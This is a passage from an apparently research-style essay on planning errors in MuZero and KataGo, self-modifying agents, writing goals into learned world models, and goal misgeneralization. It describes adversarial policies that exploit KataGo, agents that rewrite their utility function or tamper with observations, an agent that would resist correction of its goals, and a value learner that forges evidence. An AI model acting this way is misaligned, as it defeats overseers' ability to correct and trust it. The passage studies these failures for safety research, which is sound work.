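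A deeper search can correct a value network's errors if the predicted rewards are accurate and the search reaches them. Discounting alone reduces these errors very little. With 50 simulations per move, no branch can be longer than 50 steps, and at MuZero's Atari discount, an error in the value of a state 50 steps ahead still has 86 per cent of its size at the root of the search tree.

### A bias in the training loss

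Some systematic errors would remain even with unlimited data. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether the losses used to train MuZero and similar algorithms are *calibrated*, meaning that a network that minimizes the loss has learned the correct model and values.

MuZero's loss is provably calibrated if the model is deterministic, as it is in the original algorithm. It is uncalibrated for models that predict chance events by sampling, even if the model is perfect. Suppose that an action leads with equal probability to a good state worth 10 or a bad state worth 0. Training samples a next state from the model and compares its value with the outcome of a real next state. The two samples are independent, so the sampled state differs from the real one half the time. With the correct values of 10 and 0,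 the average squared error is 50. If the network values both states at 5, the average falls to 25, so training favours these incorrect values.

The resulting network predicts the average correctly but no longer distinguishes the good state from the bad one. A planner that relied on it would have no basis for choosing the good state over the bad one. MuZero's full loss also trains the value network directly on real positions, which should counteract some of this bias.

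Voelcker and colleagues correct the model's loss by drawing at least two samples from the model, estimating the variance of their values and subtracting it. They recommend training the value function separately with a standard method that compares real states with what follows them. They also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead in a random environment, which helps to justify MuZero's design. In their experiments, stochastic models still improved performance in some environments. The bias matters most for successors of MuZero that model chance, and Voelcker and colleagues note that Stochastic MuZero did not change the loss to correct this bias.

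### How accurate MuZero's model is

Jinke He and colleagues measured the errors in MuZero's own model. They trained 30 agents for 100,000 steps on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and 30 for a million steps on a deterministic version of the spacecraft-landing task Lunar Lander. They trained another 20 for 500,000 steps on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments are deterministic and show the agent everything it needs to know, the conditions MuZero was built for.

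In the first experiment, the model predicted the total reward from the agent's usual behaviour over the next few steps. Errors were close to zero over very short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizons tested, which were 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. The model was unrolled for the same number of steps during training. MuZero's model was therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced its training data.

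He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of actions, 8 steps long in Cart Pole and 4 in the other two environments. They ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them, and the model's error tended to be larger for less likely sequences. This held in all three environments throughout training and seemed to become clearer as training went on. He and colleagues suggest that the agents' behaviour became less varied, which would have left the model with less experience of alternatives.

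The third experiment used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policy at another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same stage. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating later policies, including ones that performed much better. These errors limit what planning with those models can achieve. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards.

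Finally, He and colleagues tested how well the agents could plan with these models. To isolate the model's contribution, they removed the value network from the search and estimated the value of new states by playing random actions inside the model. They ran the search with and without the policy prior and compared the learned model with the true one.

Without the prior, search in the learned model worked to some extent in Cart Pole, though far less well than search in the true model, and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With the prior, search in the learned model did better than the prior alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with that from search in the true model. In Breakout, more simulations improved the search, but it never did better than the prior alone.

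He et al. found evidence that the prior also keeps the search in areas where the model is accurate. After 2,000 training steps in Cart Pole, the model made smaller errors on sequences the search explored with the prior than on those it explored without it.

MuZero plans well partly because its prior keeps the search close to behaviour it has already practised. AIXI has no such prior, which weakens the comparison between them. As the number of simulations grows, MuZero's search eventually tries actions to which the prior assigns low probability, and the model is least accurate for those actions, so giving MuZero more computation doesn't simply make it more like AIXI.

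He and colleagues recorded how much reward the agents earned, not what they did when they failed. Their results are strong evidence that MuZero's errors depend on how familiar the behaviour is, but they don't show whether the failing agents consistently pursued some other outcome. The experiments also cover only three small environments and the original training method, and later versions that add training losses may have better models.

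### What planning contributes

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, tested MuZero on a wider range of tasks: Ms. Pacman, a smaller version called Minipacman, the Atari game Hero, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, Go on a 9×9 board and three tasks that involve controlling a simulated body. They switched the full tree search on and off at different stages and scored the results on a scale where a randomly initialized policy gets 0 and full MuZero gets 100.

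| Where the agent used the full search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, with one step of lookahead in training | 46.7 |
| Only to compute training targets | 68.5 |
| Only to choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| Also to choose actions after training | 100 |

Most of the benefit of planning therefore came during training. A trained agent that followed its policy network without searching kept about nine tenths of its performance, although search after training remained important in 9×9 Go and in Acrobot, a control task. So in most of these environments, the trained agent's behaviour depends much more on what its policy network has learned than on search when it acts. Cannell's description of a planner that consults its utility function before each action fits such an agent poorly.

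Hamrick and colleagues also gave trained agents a larger search than the agents had used in training. With 625 simulations per move, the median score was 4.7 points lower than with the original number. They suggest that errors in the model might accumulate along longer imagined sequences.

They then replaced the learned model with the environment's exact simulator, which removed every error in predicted states and rewards. Additional search now helped in most environments, but the median gain was only about 2 points. Ms. Pacman was an exception. Its scores more than doubled, though the simulator also gave the agent information a player wouldn't have, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

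The most revealing test combined the exact simulator with breadth-first search, which tries all actions to the same depth and ignores the policy prior, so the value network was the only learned part that the search used. Performance collapsed with any amount of search. In Sokoban, where five steps of search are enough to try each available action once, the agent did much worse than it would have by following its policy network alone. Hamrick and colleagues conclude that the value network makes larger errors about actions that the agent rarely takes. A search that gives every action an equal chance is likely to select one of those errors, just as the planner that considered more plans found a flaw.

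The same problem appeared when agents trained on up to 100 Minipacman mazes played a different kind of maze. With the learned model, scores rose slightly with more search, then fell sharply beyond 125 simulations. With the exact simulator, search helped somewhat more, but scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations. More planning didn't always improve results, even with a perfect model and the correct reward, because the search still relied on learned estimates at the edge of its tree.

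These results measure competence, and a lower score could come from aimless behaviour rather than the pursuit of a different goal. But they contradict the idea that planner errors shrink with more computing time. That idea matters for Cannell's argument, because designers who expected a stronger planner to correct a weaker one's mistakes could find that it made worse ones.

### Blind spots in Go programs

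The Go program KataGo is an even clearer case of faults in learned estimates. Much like AlphaZero, it uses a policy network and a value network to guide a tree search. It looks ahead using the exact rules of Go, which also define victory, so any serious misjudgement must come from its networks or the limits of its search.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo. These adversaries could evaluate positions with KataGo's network but couldn't see its parameters. The first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early and won 99.9 per cent of its games when KataGo played without search. A simple rule against premature passing stopped it completely.

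The second adversary exploits a deeper fault in KataGo by getting it to build a large group of stones in a ring and then capturing the group. Training the adversary took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. According to the 2023 version of the paper, it won every game when KataGo played without search, and 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Yet the adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

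During these games, KataGo's value network typically put the program's chance of winning above 99 per cent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. The fault affects a whole class of positions that share a recognizable feature. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start. The adversary won 6.1 per cent of its games against another superhuman Go program and 3.5 per cent against a third, without having trained on either.

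More search reduced the problem but didn't remove it. KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million simulations per move, and 72 per cent of 50 with ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on powerful consumer hardware. KataGo's search uses the exact rules of Go, so it can in principle find the capture by looking far enough ahead, but MuZero's search might never find it because its learned model could fail to predict it.

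KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its training games from positions where such an attack was under way. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a version running 32 simulations per move. But after further training, the adversary used a slightly different form of the attack to win 47 per cent of 400 games against the improved network running 4,096 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues think that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit.

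Whether KataGo pursued the wrong goal in these games depends on what counts as a goal. Its search always favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning, and nothing suggests that it was directed at any outcome other than victory. Its failures look like incompetence in one kind of position, but they are more serious than random mistakes because an opponent who knows about the fault can trigger it deliberately. Even without an opponent, a planner's own search may lead it to the same kind of fault.

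### Agents that can change themselves

So far, errors have changed which plans an agent chooses but not its specified utility function. An agent that can rewrite its own program could also change that function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, study this possibility for agents that optimize perfectly. In their model, one part of each action affects the world, and the other selects the policy or utility function the agent will use in the next step.

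Whether an agent that can modify itself keeps its utility function depends on how it evaluates its future. A *hedonistic* agent judges each future state by the utility function it will have at that time, so it does best by replacing its utility function with one that always returns 1. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make this replacement, after which it has no reason to play well.

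An *ignorant* agent uses its current utility function but assumes that its current policy will choose all its later actions. It is indifferent to self-modification and could damage itself by accident. Agents designed as if they stood outside their environment, such as AIXI, are typically ignorant in this sense.

A *realistic* agent judges the future by its current utility function and correctly predicts how a modification would change its behaviour. If the chess agent were realistic, it would predict that changing its utility function to always return 1 would make it win fewer games, so it would leave the function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. The agent could still tamper with its observations, and if the original utility function was wrong,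 the agent will resist attempts to correct it.

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that this safety depends on perfect optimization. They consider an agent whose choices at the start may cost it up to $\varepsilon$ of its expected discounted utility. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the loss in the value still ahead of it can be as large as

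$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right),$$

up to a constant factor. The first term grows exponentially, because discounting makes distant losses look small today. Suppose an agent with MuZero's Atari discount considers switching to a policy that works perfectly for 2,000 steps and then achieves nothing forever. The switch will eventually cost it 333, but discounted to the present the loss is only about 0.8. An agent that tolerates errors of up to 1 might accept it.

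By contrast, Tětek and colleagues prove that if an agent optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong utility function, model or discount rate, the ability to modify itself doesn't increase its worst possible loss. For example, with an error of at most 0.01 in the utility of each step, the agent loses at most 6.7 utility out of 333 at the same discount, however long it runs. The agent keeps acting well by its almost correct standards and has no reason to adopt a successor with worse standards.

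This partly reverses Cannell's view of which errors are dangerous. For agents that can rewrite themselves, a small planning error can grow until the agent no longer serves its original goal, while a small error in the utility function stays small. His argument remains strong when the error in the utility function is large, as with a function that counts every light blue object as a diamond tool.

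The theorem describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every imperfect agent would drift. They assume the agent can make any modification at any time and that no human corrects it. The drift matters only to people who care about the distant future more than the agent's discount rate implies. For many systems, the designers probably chose the discount merely to make planning easier, and the drift would matter a good deal to them.

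A fully trained copy of MuZero can't modify itself, because no move in a game can alter its parameters. Its ordinary training doesn't count as self-modification, because Everitt and colleagues treat an agent that learns from data by a fixed rule as following a single policy. The theorems apply to possible successors that act in the physical world and can influence their own code or the code of the systems that replace them.

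### Telling a mistake from a goal

Tětek and colleagues suggest replacing their worst case with a probability distribution over errors. This could show whether typical planning errors lead to drift or whether the worst case requires an unlikely series of choices. Similar work on ordinary planning would need to describe how often learned networks make the rare, very large errors that a search is likely to select.

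Researchers could test this more directly in systems like MuZero, but they would have to record what agents do when they fail, not just their scores. Cannell's Minecraft proposal would make a good test. Researchers could give an agent the exact game simulator and a hand-written function that counts diamond tools, so that it learned only the value and policy networks. They could train 16 copies from different random starting points and move them all to unfamiliar maps.

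If planning errors only make the copies less competent, the copies should fail in different ways, and more search should bring them back to making diamond tools. If the errors act like a goal, many copies should collect the same useless thing, and more search should at first make them better at collecting it. Averaging the value estimates of all 16 copies would help distinguish the two cases because it would reduce independent errors to a quarter of their size but leave shared errors unchanged. Repeating the test with a learned model instead of the simulator would show how much the model adds to either kind of failure.

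## Whether a goal can be written into a learned world model

Cannell's Minecraft recipe requires designers to find where an agent's learned world model represents diamond tools, and then write a function that counts them. The model's contents are unlabeled, and training may not lead it to represent diamond tools at all.

### Versions of AIXI with a utility function

Cannell assumed that AIXI could pursue a utility function instead of a reward. Several researchers have defined such agents, which differ in what the utility function can refer to.

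The simplest versions of the utility function score the agent's history. Alex Mennen's *a utility maximizing varient of aixi* (2012) discusses one that replaces the sum of rewards with a single score for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Mennen objects that this function still depends only on what the agent can see, so the agent would do best by controlling its own input.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter develop this approach rigorously. Their agent keeps AIXI's universal mixture, but its perceptions need not include rewards. The designer supplies a function $u$ that assigns a score to every possible history, including those that break off early. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if $u$ is continuous, which roughly means events in the distant future can change the score only slightly.

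Without this condition, the agent may have no best policy. Suppose it can press a button once, and pressing it at step $t$ is worth $1 - 1/t$. The value is 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100, so pressing one step later is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. The theorem excludes such cases but otherwise lets the designer choose $u$. Someone who wants diamond tools would have to specify how many tools each possible history of camera images implies.

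Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent could learn which utility function to use. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains, his agent has a probability distribution over utility functions and a rule for updating it from experience. It chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h),$$

where $h$ is a possible future history and $U$ a candidate utility function. The agent judges each future by the utility functions that would seem likely if that future came about.

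The designers have to supply the candidate goals and decide what counts as evidence for each. A careless rule for evidence would give the agent a reason to manipulate it. Suppose the agent expects to have 3 diamond tools and 10 blocks of wool, and thinks its designers are equally likely to want to maximize either one. Its expected utility is $0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 10 = 6.5$. If it could forge a note that raised the probability of wool to 0.9, its expected utility would rise to 9.3 without it making any more tools or wool.

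Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* comes closest to Cannell's recipe. The agent first finds the single program $q$ that best explains its history, taking account of the program's length. It then computes utility from the program's internal states $z$ as well as the history:

$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q)\, u_q(h, z).$$

This utility can refer to something the agent never observes, if the program has a variable for it. In Hibbard's first example, the environment has three binary variables, and the agent sees two of them. The agent's goal is to match one of its actions to "the environment variable that is not observed". The designer can write this description before the agent has learned anything, and exactly one variable in the finished model fits it.

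Hibbard's agent also has no reason to use a delusion box, which replaces its observations, because hiding the two visible variables would make it worse at guessing the third. In his second example, the agent averages 0.875 per step if it observes the environment directly and 0.5 if it keeps the box on. Hibbard acknowledges that these examples are not a general proof. In a deterministic environment, an agent with an accurate model would no longer need to observe anything, so it would lose this reason to avoid the box.

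The designer's description might also match several variables in the learned model, or none. Hibbard thinks text, images and other data could identify people and properties such as their health, but he assumes that an algorithm for matching them to the model already exists. Cannell's second step depends on the same kind of matching.

### The diamond maximizer

The diamond maximizer problem, which the commenter raised in the discussion of Cannell's recipe, isolates this difficulty. In *Diamond maximizer*, Yudkowsky (2015) allows the agent vast computing power. He defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, which leaves little doubt about what the designers want. In the simplest version, the agent's computer is outside its environment, as AIXI's is. Yudkowsky thinks the main remaining problem would be connecting the definition of diamond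 to the agent's model of the world.

*Ontology identification*, an article on LessWrong, explains why it is hard to write a goal into AIXI*tl*'s world model. The programs AIXI*tl* considers must predict the agent's camera images, but they can do so in any way. One might simulate every atom in the room, while another might simulate a distant civilization whose members work out what the camera will show. No general rule could extract the number of diamonds from both.

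The article next supposes that every hypothesis describes a world of classical atoms, in which the number 6 marks each carbon atom. Designers could write a function that counts the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. But the real world isn't made of classical atoms. After the agent saw the results of quantum experiments, its simplest remaining hypothesis would be a gigantic computer, built from classical atoms, that simulated quantum physics and sent the results to the agent's camera. The agent would try to make diamonds in the imaginary world that contained this computer, and it is unclear what it would do in the real world.

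A sensible agent would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons and keep making diamonds. The article calls this adjustment "utility rebinding" but gives no formula for it.

De Blanc (2011) gives a partial answer in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent replaces its model with one in which its utility function is no longer defined. For models with finitely many states, de Blanc constructs a map $\phi$ from each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map in the other direction. The agent can then use $\phi$ to score a new state by the average utility of the corresponding old states.

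De Blanc chooses maps that let each model simulate the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, takes an action there and translates the result back, it should get nearly the same result as taking the action in the new model. The two models should also predict similar observations. The method looks for the pair of maps that minimizes the total mismatch.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere in between. It then discovers there are five squares. The best maps from ten runs matched each end of the old corridor to the same end of the new one, and matched the new middle square to the old second and third squares with a probability of about one half each. As expected, the right-hand end kept a utility of 1 and every other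 square had 0.

When a goal could carry over to the new model in more than one way, the method selects one for the designer. If the agent had wanted to stand on the old third square, the same map would give the five new squares utilities of 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 0. The agent would go to the fourth square, next to the right-hand end, but a designer who had meant "two steps from the left" would want it on the third. The old model doesn't determine which translation is right, because "next to the right-hand end" and "two steps from the left" described the same square in it.

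De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. The method also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same.

According to *ontology identification*, this problem will probably arise before an agent discovers new physics, when it finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds. MuZero's training updates adjust the networks that produce its hidden states, so a function written for one version's hidden states may give wrong results on a later version's. Cannell avoids this in Minecraft by assuming a perfect model, which never has to change.

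### What MuZero's hidden states can leave out

The diamonds may be hard to find in the programs AIXI uses as hypotheses, but those programs must account for everything that affects what the agent will see. If the agent puts diamonds in a chest and opens it a year later, a program that no longer represents them will predict the wrong image, and AIXI will discard that program.

MuZero's training contains no such test. *Self-Consistent Models and Values* (2021) points out that MuZero's loss has no term for the hidden states themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents this as a strength, because a model can be bad at reproducing images and still be good for making decisions. But the missing term becomes a problem if designers later want the model to serve a different goal.

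Suppose MuZero learns to play Minecraft for a score based only on how far the player travels. Take two situations, $x$ and $y$, that are identical except that a nearby chest holds ten diamond tools in $x$ and none in $y$. If the tools never affect the score, the correct reward, value and policy are the same in both situations. The representation network $h$ can therefore give them the same hidden state without increasing its loss. But if $h(x) = h(y)$, then for any counting function $d$,

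$$d(h(x)) = d(h(y)).$$

However it is written, the function has to return the same number for ten tools as for none.

This kind of merging is possible in theory. He et al. relate properly value-equivalent models to a type of abstraction that ignores differences between states unless they affect the values of actions. There is also some evidence that value shapes MuZero's hidden states. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (2021) plotted them for MountainCar, in which a weak car has to build up speed to climb a hill. States with low and high values are often neighbours in the real state space, but they lay on opposite sides of the plot. This is only weak evidence that MuZero discards information, because states with similar values in MountainCar also tend to be only a few moves apart.

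MuZero's loss allows merging but doesn't require it. Apart from a mild penalty on large parameters, nothing in the loss discourages extra information, so the hidden state might keep traces of the tools by accident. Diamond tools would also affect most realistic scores, since a diamond pickaxe digs faster than an iron one. Even then, the hidden state might record only that the player has a good pickaxe, which is enough to predict the score but not to count the pickaxes.

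MuZero's limited input is another problem. In Atari it receives 32 images, which would cover only 1.6 seconds of Minecraft at 20 images per second. Ten seconds after the player closed a chest and walked away, the input would contain no information about what was inside. To count stored tools, the agent would need a longer memory as well as a different loss.

### Training the model to keep more

Designers could add losses that train the model to represent more of its environment. In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) tested three such losses with MuZero, aiming to improve its performance in unfamiliar situations. The losses would also affect whether its hidden states represent diamond tools.

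The first loss trains an additional network to reconstruct images from hidden states. This would penalize hidden states that omit a visible tool, though perhaps not enough. A 16 by 16 pixel icon takes up about 0.1 per cent of a 640 by 360 image, so leaving it out would barely change the average error. Anand and colleagues added a penalty for the largest error at any pixel, which encourages the network to reproduce the hardest details too.

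The contrastive loss trains the model to distinguish an image that came soon after the current one from unrelated images. The model might succeed by recognizing the landscape and ignoring the player's tools. The third loss trains the model to predict its own later hidden states, and seems to offer the least protection against this omission. If those states already omit the tools, the model can predict them accurately without representing the tools.

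Anand and colleagues first used Procgen, a set of 16 Atari-like games that generate new levels automatically. MuZero trained on 500 levels of each game and then played levels not used in training. After 30 million frames, it did better than the best earlier methods did after 200 million, and the additional losses improved its scores further.

Anand and colleagues also used Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. In the hardest test, the agent trained on 45 tasks and then had to learn others with unfamiliar reward functions. Planning and the additional losses helped less here. This test is more relevant to Cannell's recipe, which keeps the environment but changes the reward. The result suggests a model that helps an agent cope with new surroundings may not help it much with a new goal. However, Anand and colleagues measured task success, not what the hidden states represented.

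*Demystifying MuZero Planning* makes MuZero's hidden states interpretable by reconstructing observations from them. MuZero was trained on 9×9 Go, Gomoku (a game of getting five stones in a row) and three Atari games, with additional losses for reconstruction and for keeping hidden states consistent. The model learned better hidden states in the board games than in Atari, and became less accurate the further ahead it predicted. MuZero still played well because its planning corrected some of the errors.

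Cannell's planner would apply its counting function to these imagined future states, where the model is least reliable, and would tend to pick plans whose predicted count was too high.

A more direct solution is to reward the agent for diamond tools from the start. In a simulator, designers can read the number of tools from the game's code and reward each increase. MuZero then has to represent whatever it needs to predict that reward, so nobody has to find the tools in its hidden states, and Cannell's second step is unnecessary. But the goal is then a training signal, which the commenter distrusted, rather than a fixed function inside the agent. Outside a simulator, designers would also need another way to count the tools.

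### Finding diamonds in Minecraft

The closest real experiments used Dreamer, a series of algorithms that learn a world model and train a policy on imagined experience. DreamerV3, whose results Danijar Hafner and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was the first algorithm to obtain diamonds in Minecraft without human examples or a curriculum. Every copy they trained found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play.

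DreamerV3's model learns to reconstruct observations as well as predict rewards. In Minecraft, these observations included the number of each item the player was carrying. Accurate reconstruction therefore required keeping track of diamonds even when they didn't affect the reward. In tests on a range of tasks, Hafner and colleagues found that DreamerV3 depended more on what it learned from reconstruction than from predicting rewards and values.

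The agent received a reward of 1 for each of 12 milestones, from collecting a log to finding a diamond. Each milestone counted only once per game, so a second diamond earned no further reward. The agent also received tiny rewards for gaining health and tiny penalties for losing it.

Later in 2025, Dreamer 4 learned from recordings of people playing Minecraft, without practising in the game itself. Its model predicts future video images from the player's mouse and keyboard actions. Hafner and colleagues then trained it to predict rewards for particular tasks, and used those predictions to train a policy on imagined play. The agent obtained an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent of its games and a diamond in 0.7 per cent.

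These experiments support the first step of Cannell's recipe, since they show that an agent can learn a model of Minecraft good enough to plan long sequences of actions. They don't test the second or third step. Hafner and colleagues trained their agents with rewards for progress towards diamonds, and didn't replace those rewards with a function that counted objects in the finished model. Their agents also didn't consult such a function before each action. He and colleagues note that Dreamer uses its imagined experience only to compute a policy.

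DreamerV3 would still be a good starting point for testing the recipe. Its model can translate a hidden state back into a list of the items the agent is carrying, and designers could write a function that counts the diamond tools in that list. The function would miss tools stored in a chest, so an agent that maximized it might avoid putting its tools away.

### Finding a person's goals

Designers of more general agents would want to specify goals much harder to describe than diamond tools. *Finding Goals in the World Model* (2022) proposes looking for a person's goals inside the model instead of writing them by hand. It assumes an agent like EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero that learns from less data, but with a separate world model trained only to predict observations.

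One program would locate a particular person in the model and estimate how that person chooses actions. A second would infer what utility function those choices serve. It would prefer simple utility functions and those that the person pursues effectively, compared with someone acting at random. In a simplified version of the formula, each candidate $U$ has the weight

$$2^{-K(U)} \times \frac{1}{p(U)},$$

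where $K(U)$ is its length in bits and $p(U)$ is the probability that a random policy would achieve more of it than the person does.

Suppose one candidate goal takes 20 bits to describe, and a random policy beats the person at it with probability 1/1,024. Another takes 25 bits, but a random policy beats the person at it with probability of about one in a million. The second has 32 times the weight of the first, because the person's success at pursuing it outweighs its extra length.

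The researchers implemented a small example with a few possible policies and utility functions, but they didn't know how to identify which computations inside a neural network represent a person. Their method might also select a chess program, which could pursue a simpler goal more effectively than any human. After working on the proposal, one of them concluded that inner misalignment was its main problem, and another came to doubt that systems like EfficientZero would lead to general AI.

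Better models could make a person's goals harder to find. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard expects future systems to learn models of society too complex for any human to understand, which would make it difficult for designers to build in safeguards. An agent with such a model might represent people accurately but in a form its designers couldn't recognize.

### Testing a written goal

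Researchers could test Cannell's second step with existing methods. They could train three models on the same recordings of Minecraft, with a reward unrelated to diamonds. One model would use MuZero's ordinary loss, another would also reconstruct images, and a third would predict the player's inventory as well. They could then train a probe, a small network that predicts the number of diamond tools from a model's hidden state.

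If the probe failed on the first model but worked on the others, this would suggest that MuZero's training discarded information about the tools and that the additional losses preserved it. The test should include tools in closed chests and states that the model predicted many steps ahead. Because a probe is learned, even a good result would fall short of the hand-written function that Cannell described.

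The next test would be to have one planner maximize the probe's count and another maximize the true count in the exact simulator, then compare them at different amounts of search. If the first planner predicted three tools and made three with 50 simulations per move, but predicted twelve and made two with 5,000, the extra search would be finding states where the probe overcounted.

Finally, the researchers could create a small ontological crisis by training the model further on unfamiliar parts of the game while leaving the probe unchanged. If the count stayed accurate, designers could let the agent keep learning without redefining its goal. Otherwise, they would have to find the model's representation of diamond tools again after each substantial update, and couldn't safely leave the agent to learn new domains by itself.

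## What trained agents pursue when conditions change

Designers who can't write a goal into an agent's world model have to train the agent on a reward and hope that it pursues the same thing in new conditions. The agent may instead lose its skills and get stuck or act at random, or it may keep its skills but use them to pursue a different goal, which is called goal misgeneralization. Both failures lower its score, so designers can't tell them apart by the score alone.

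### Telling a changed goal from lost competence

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of the problem and proposed a formal test for it. The test compares two explanations of the path $\tau$ that an agent takes. In one, the agent pursues some reward function $R$. In the other, it follows a fixed rule $d$ that reacts to whatever is in front of it. The probability of the path under each explanation is an average over all the candidates:

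$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d),$$

where $\eta$ is the prior weight of each candidate. An agent has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, the larger of the two.

Langosco and colleagues tried the test on scripted paths through a 20×20 grid. A path that led straight to where the goal used to be was about 8 million times as likely under the first explanation as under the second. For a path that mostly wandered at random, the second explanation was about 20 times as likely as the first. In a video game, the sums are too large to compute and sensible priors are hard to choose, so for their main experiments they relied on watching the agents' behavior.

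Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, add the condition that the agent is still capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training would let it do the task well. They call the definition provisional. It requires only that the agent's behaviour looks like a good way of achieving a goal, not that the agent represents one internally.

### A coin in the wrong place

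In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random place within the agent's reach. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

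Their scores alone would have been misleading. In a later experiment of the same kind, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the altered levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent because the coin is often in the way. Without that comparison, the trained agent's score would look like partial success. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

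When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agents missed it far less often in the test. If an agent that always runs right misses the coin in about 41 per cent of such levels, as in the 2023 experiment, it loses an average of about $0.02 \times 0.41 \times 10 = 0.08$ points per training level, less than 1 per cent of the points available. This small penalty seems to have been enough to shift the agents towards the coin.

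*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes such cases by the share of levels that distinguish the true goal from a proxy, which is $\alpha$ in training and a larger $\beta$ after deployment. The risk of misgeneralization is greatest when $\alpha$ is close to 0 and matters most when $\beta$ is close to 1. In the original CoinRun training, $\alpha$ was 0.

The kind of variation matters as well as the amount. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze game to find a piece of cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was later placed elsewhere, the agent still went to that corner. They then trained agents with the cheese placed randomly in a region around the corner. Going to the exact corner was no longer a perfect strategy, but the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

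These remedies teach an agent to pursue the coin or the cheese, which is not the same as pursuing reward. The coin was worth 10 points in every level, so an agent that wants coins and an agent that wants points would still behave identically. Telling them apart would have required levels with worthless coins. The CoinRun experiments show that training on a correct reward can produce the wrong goal, but even the successful agents are not evidence that training produces reward seekers like AIXI.

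### Ignoring a visible reward

One of Shah and colleagues' examples comes closer to testing that view, because the agent could see its own rewards. In a simulated three-dimensional world, it had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes. It gained reward for entering the correct next sphere and lost reward for entering a wrong one. During training, an expert partner often visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

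Shah and colleagues then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following it, even though the agent's input included the negative rewards, and did far worse than a policy that moved at random. It still found its way around obstacles and kept up with the anti-expert, so it had not lost its skills. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it did lose its competence, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent.

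AIXI would treat the first negative reward as evidence that the partner was wrong, because its hypotheses include worlds with unreliable partners. The trained agent had never met an unreliable partner, so it had never needed to check its rewards for signs of one. This is a problem for the idea that showing rewards to a capable agent will make it pursue them. But the agent's training was narrow, and Wyeth's argument concerns systems trained on a very wide range of tasks. The developers suggested training the agent with more varied partners, so that it would learn when not to follow them.

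Continued learning may correct such a mistake too late. In another of Shah and colleagues' examples, an agent that never stopped learning earned rewards for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While the agent was unskilled, chopping faster always earned it more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. When the researchers set the minimum regrowth rate to zero, the agent drove the trees extinct, and later learning could not bring them back.

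### What would carry over to a planner

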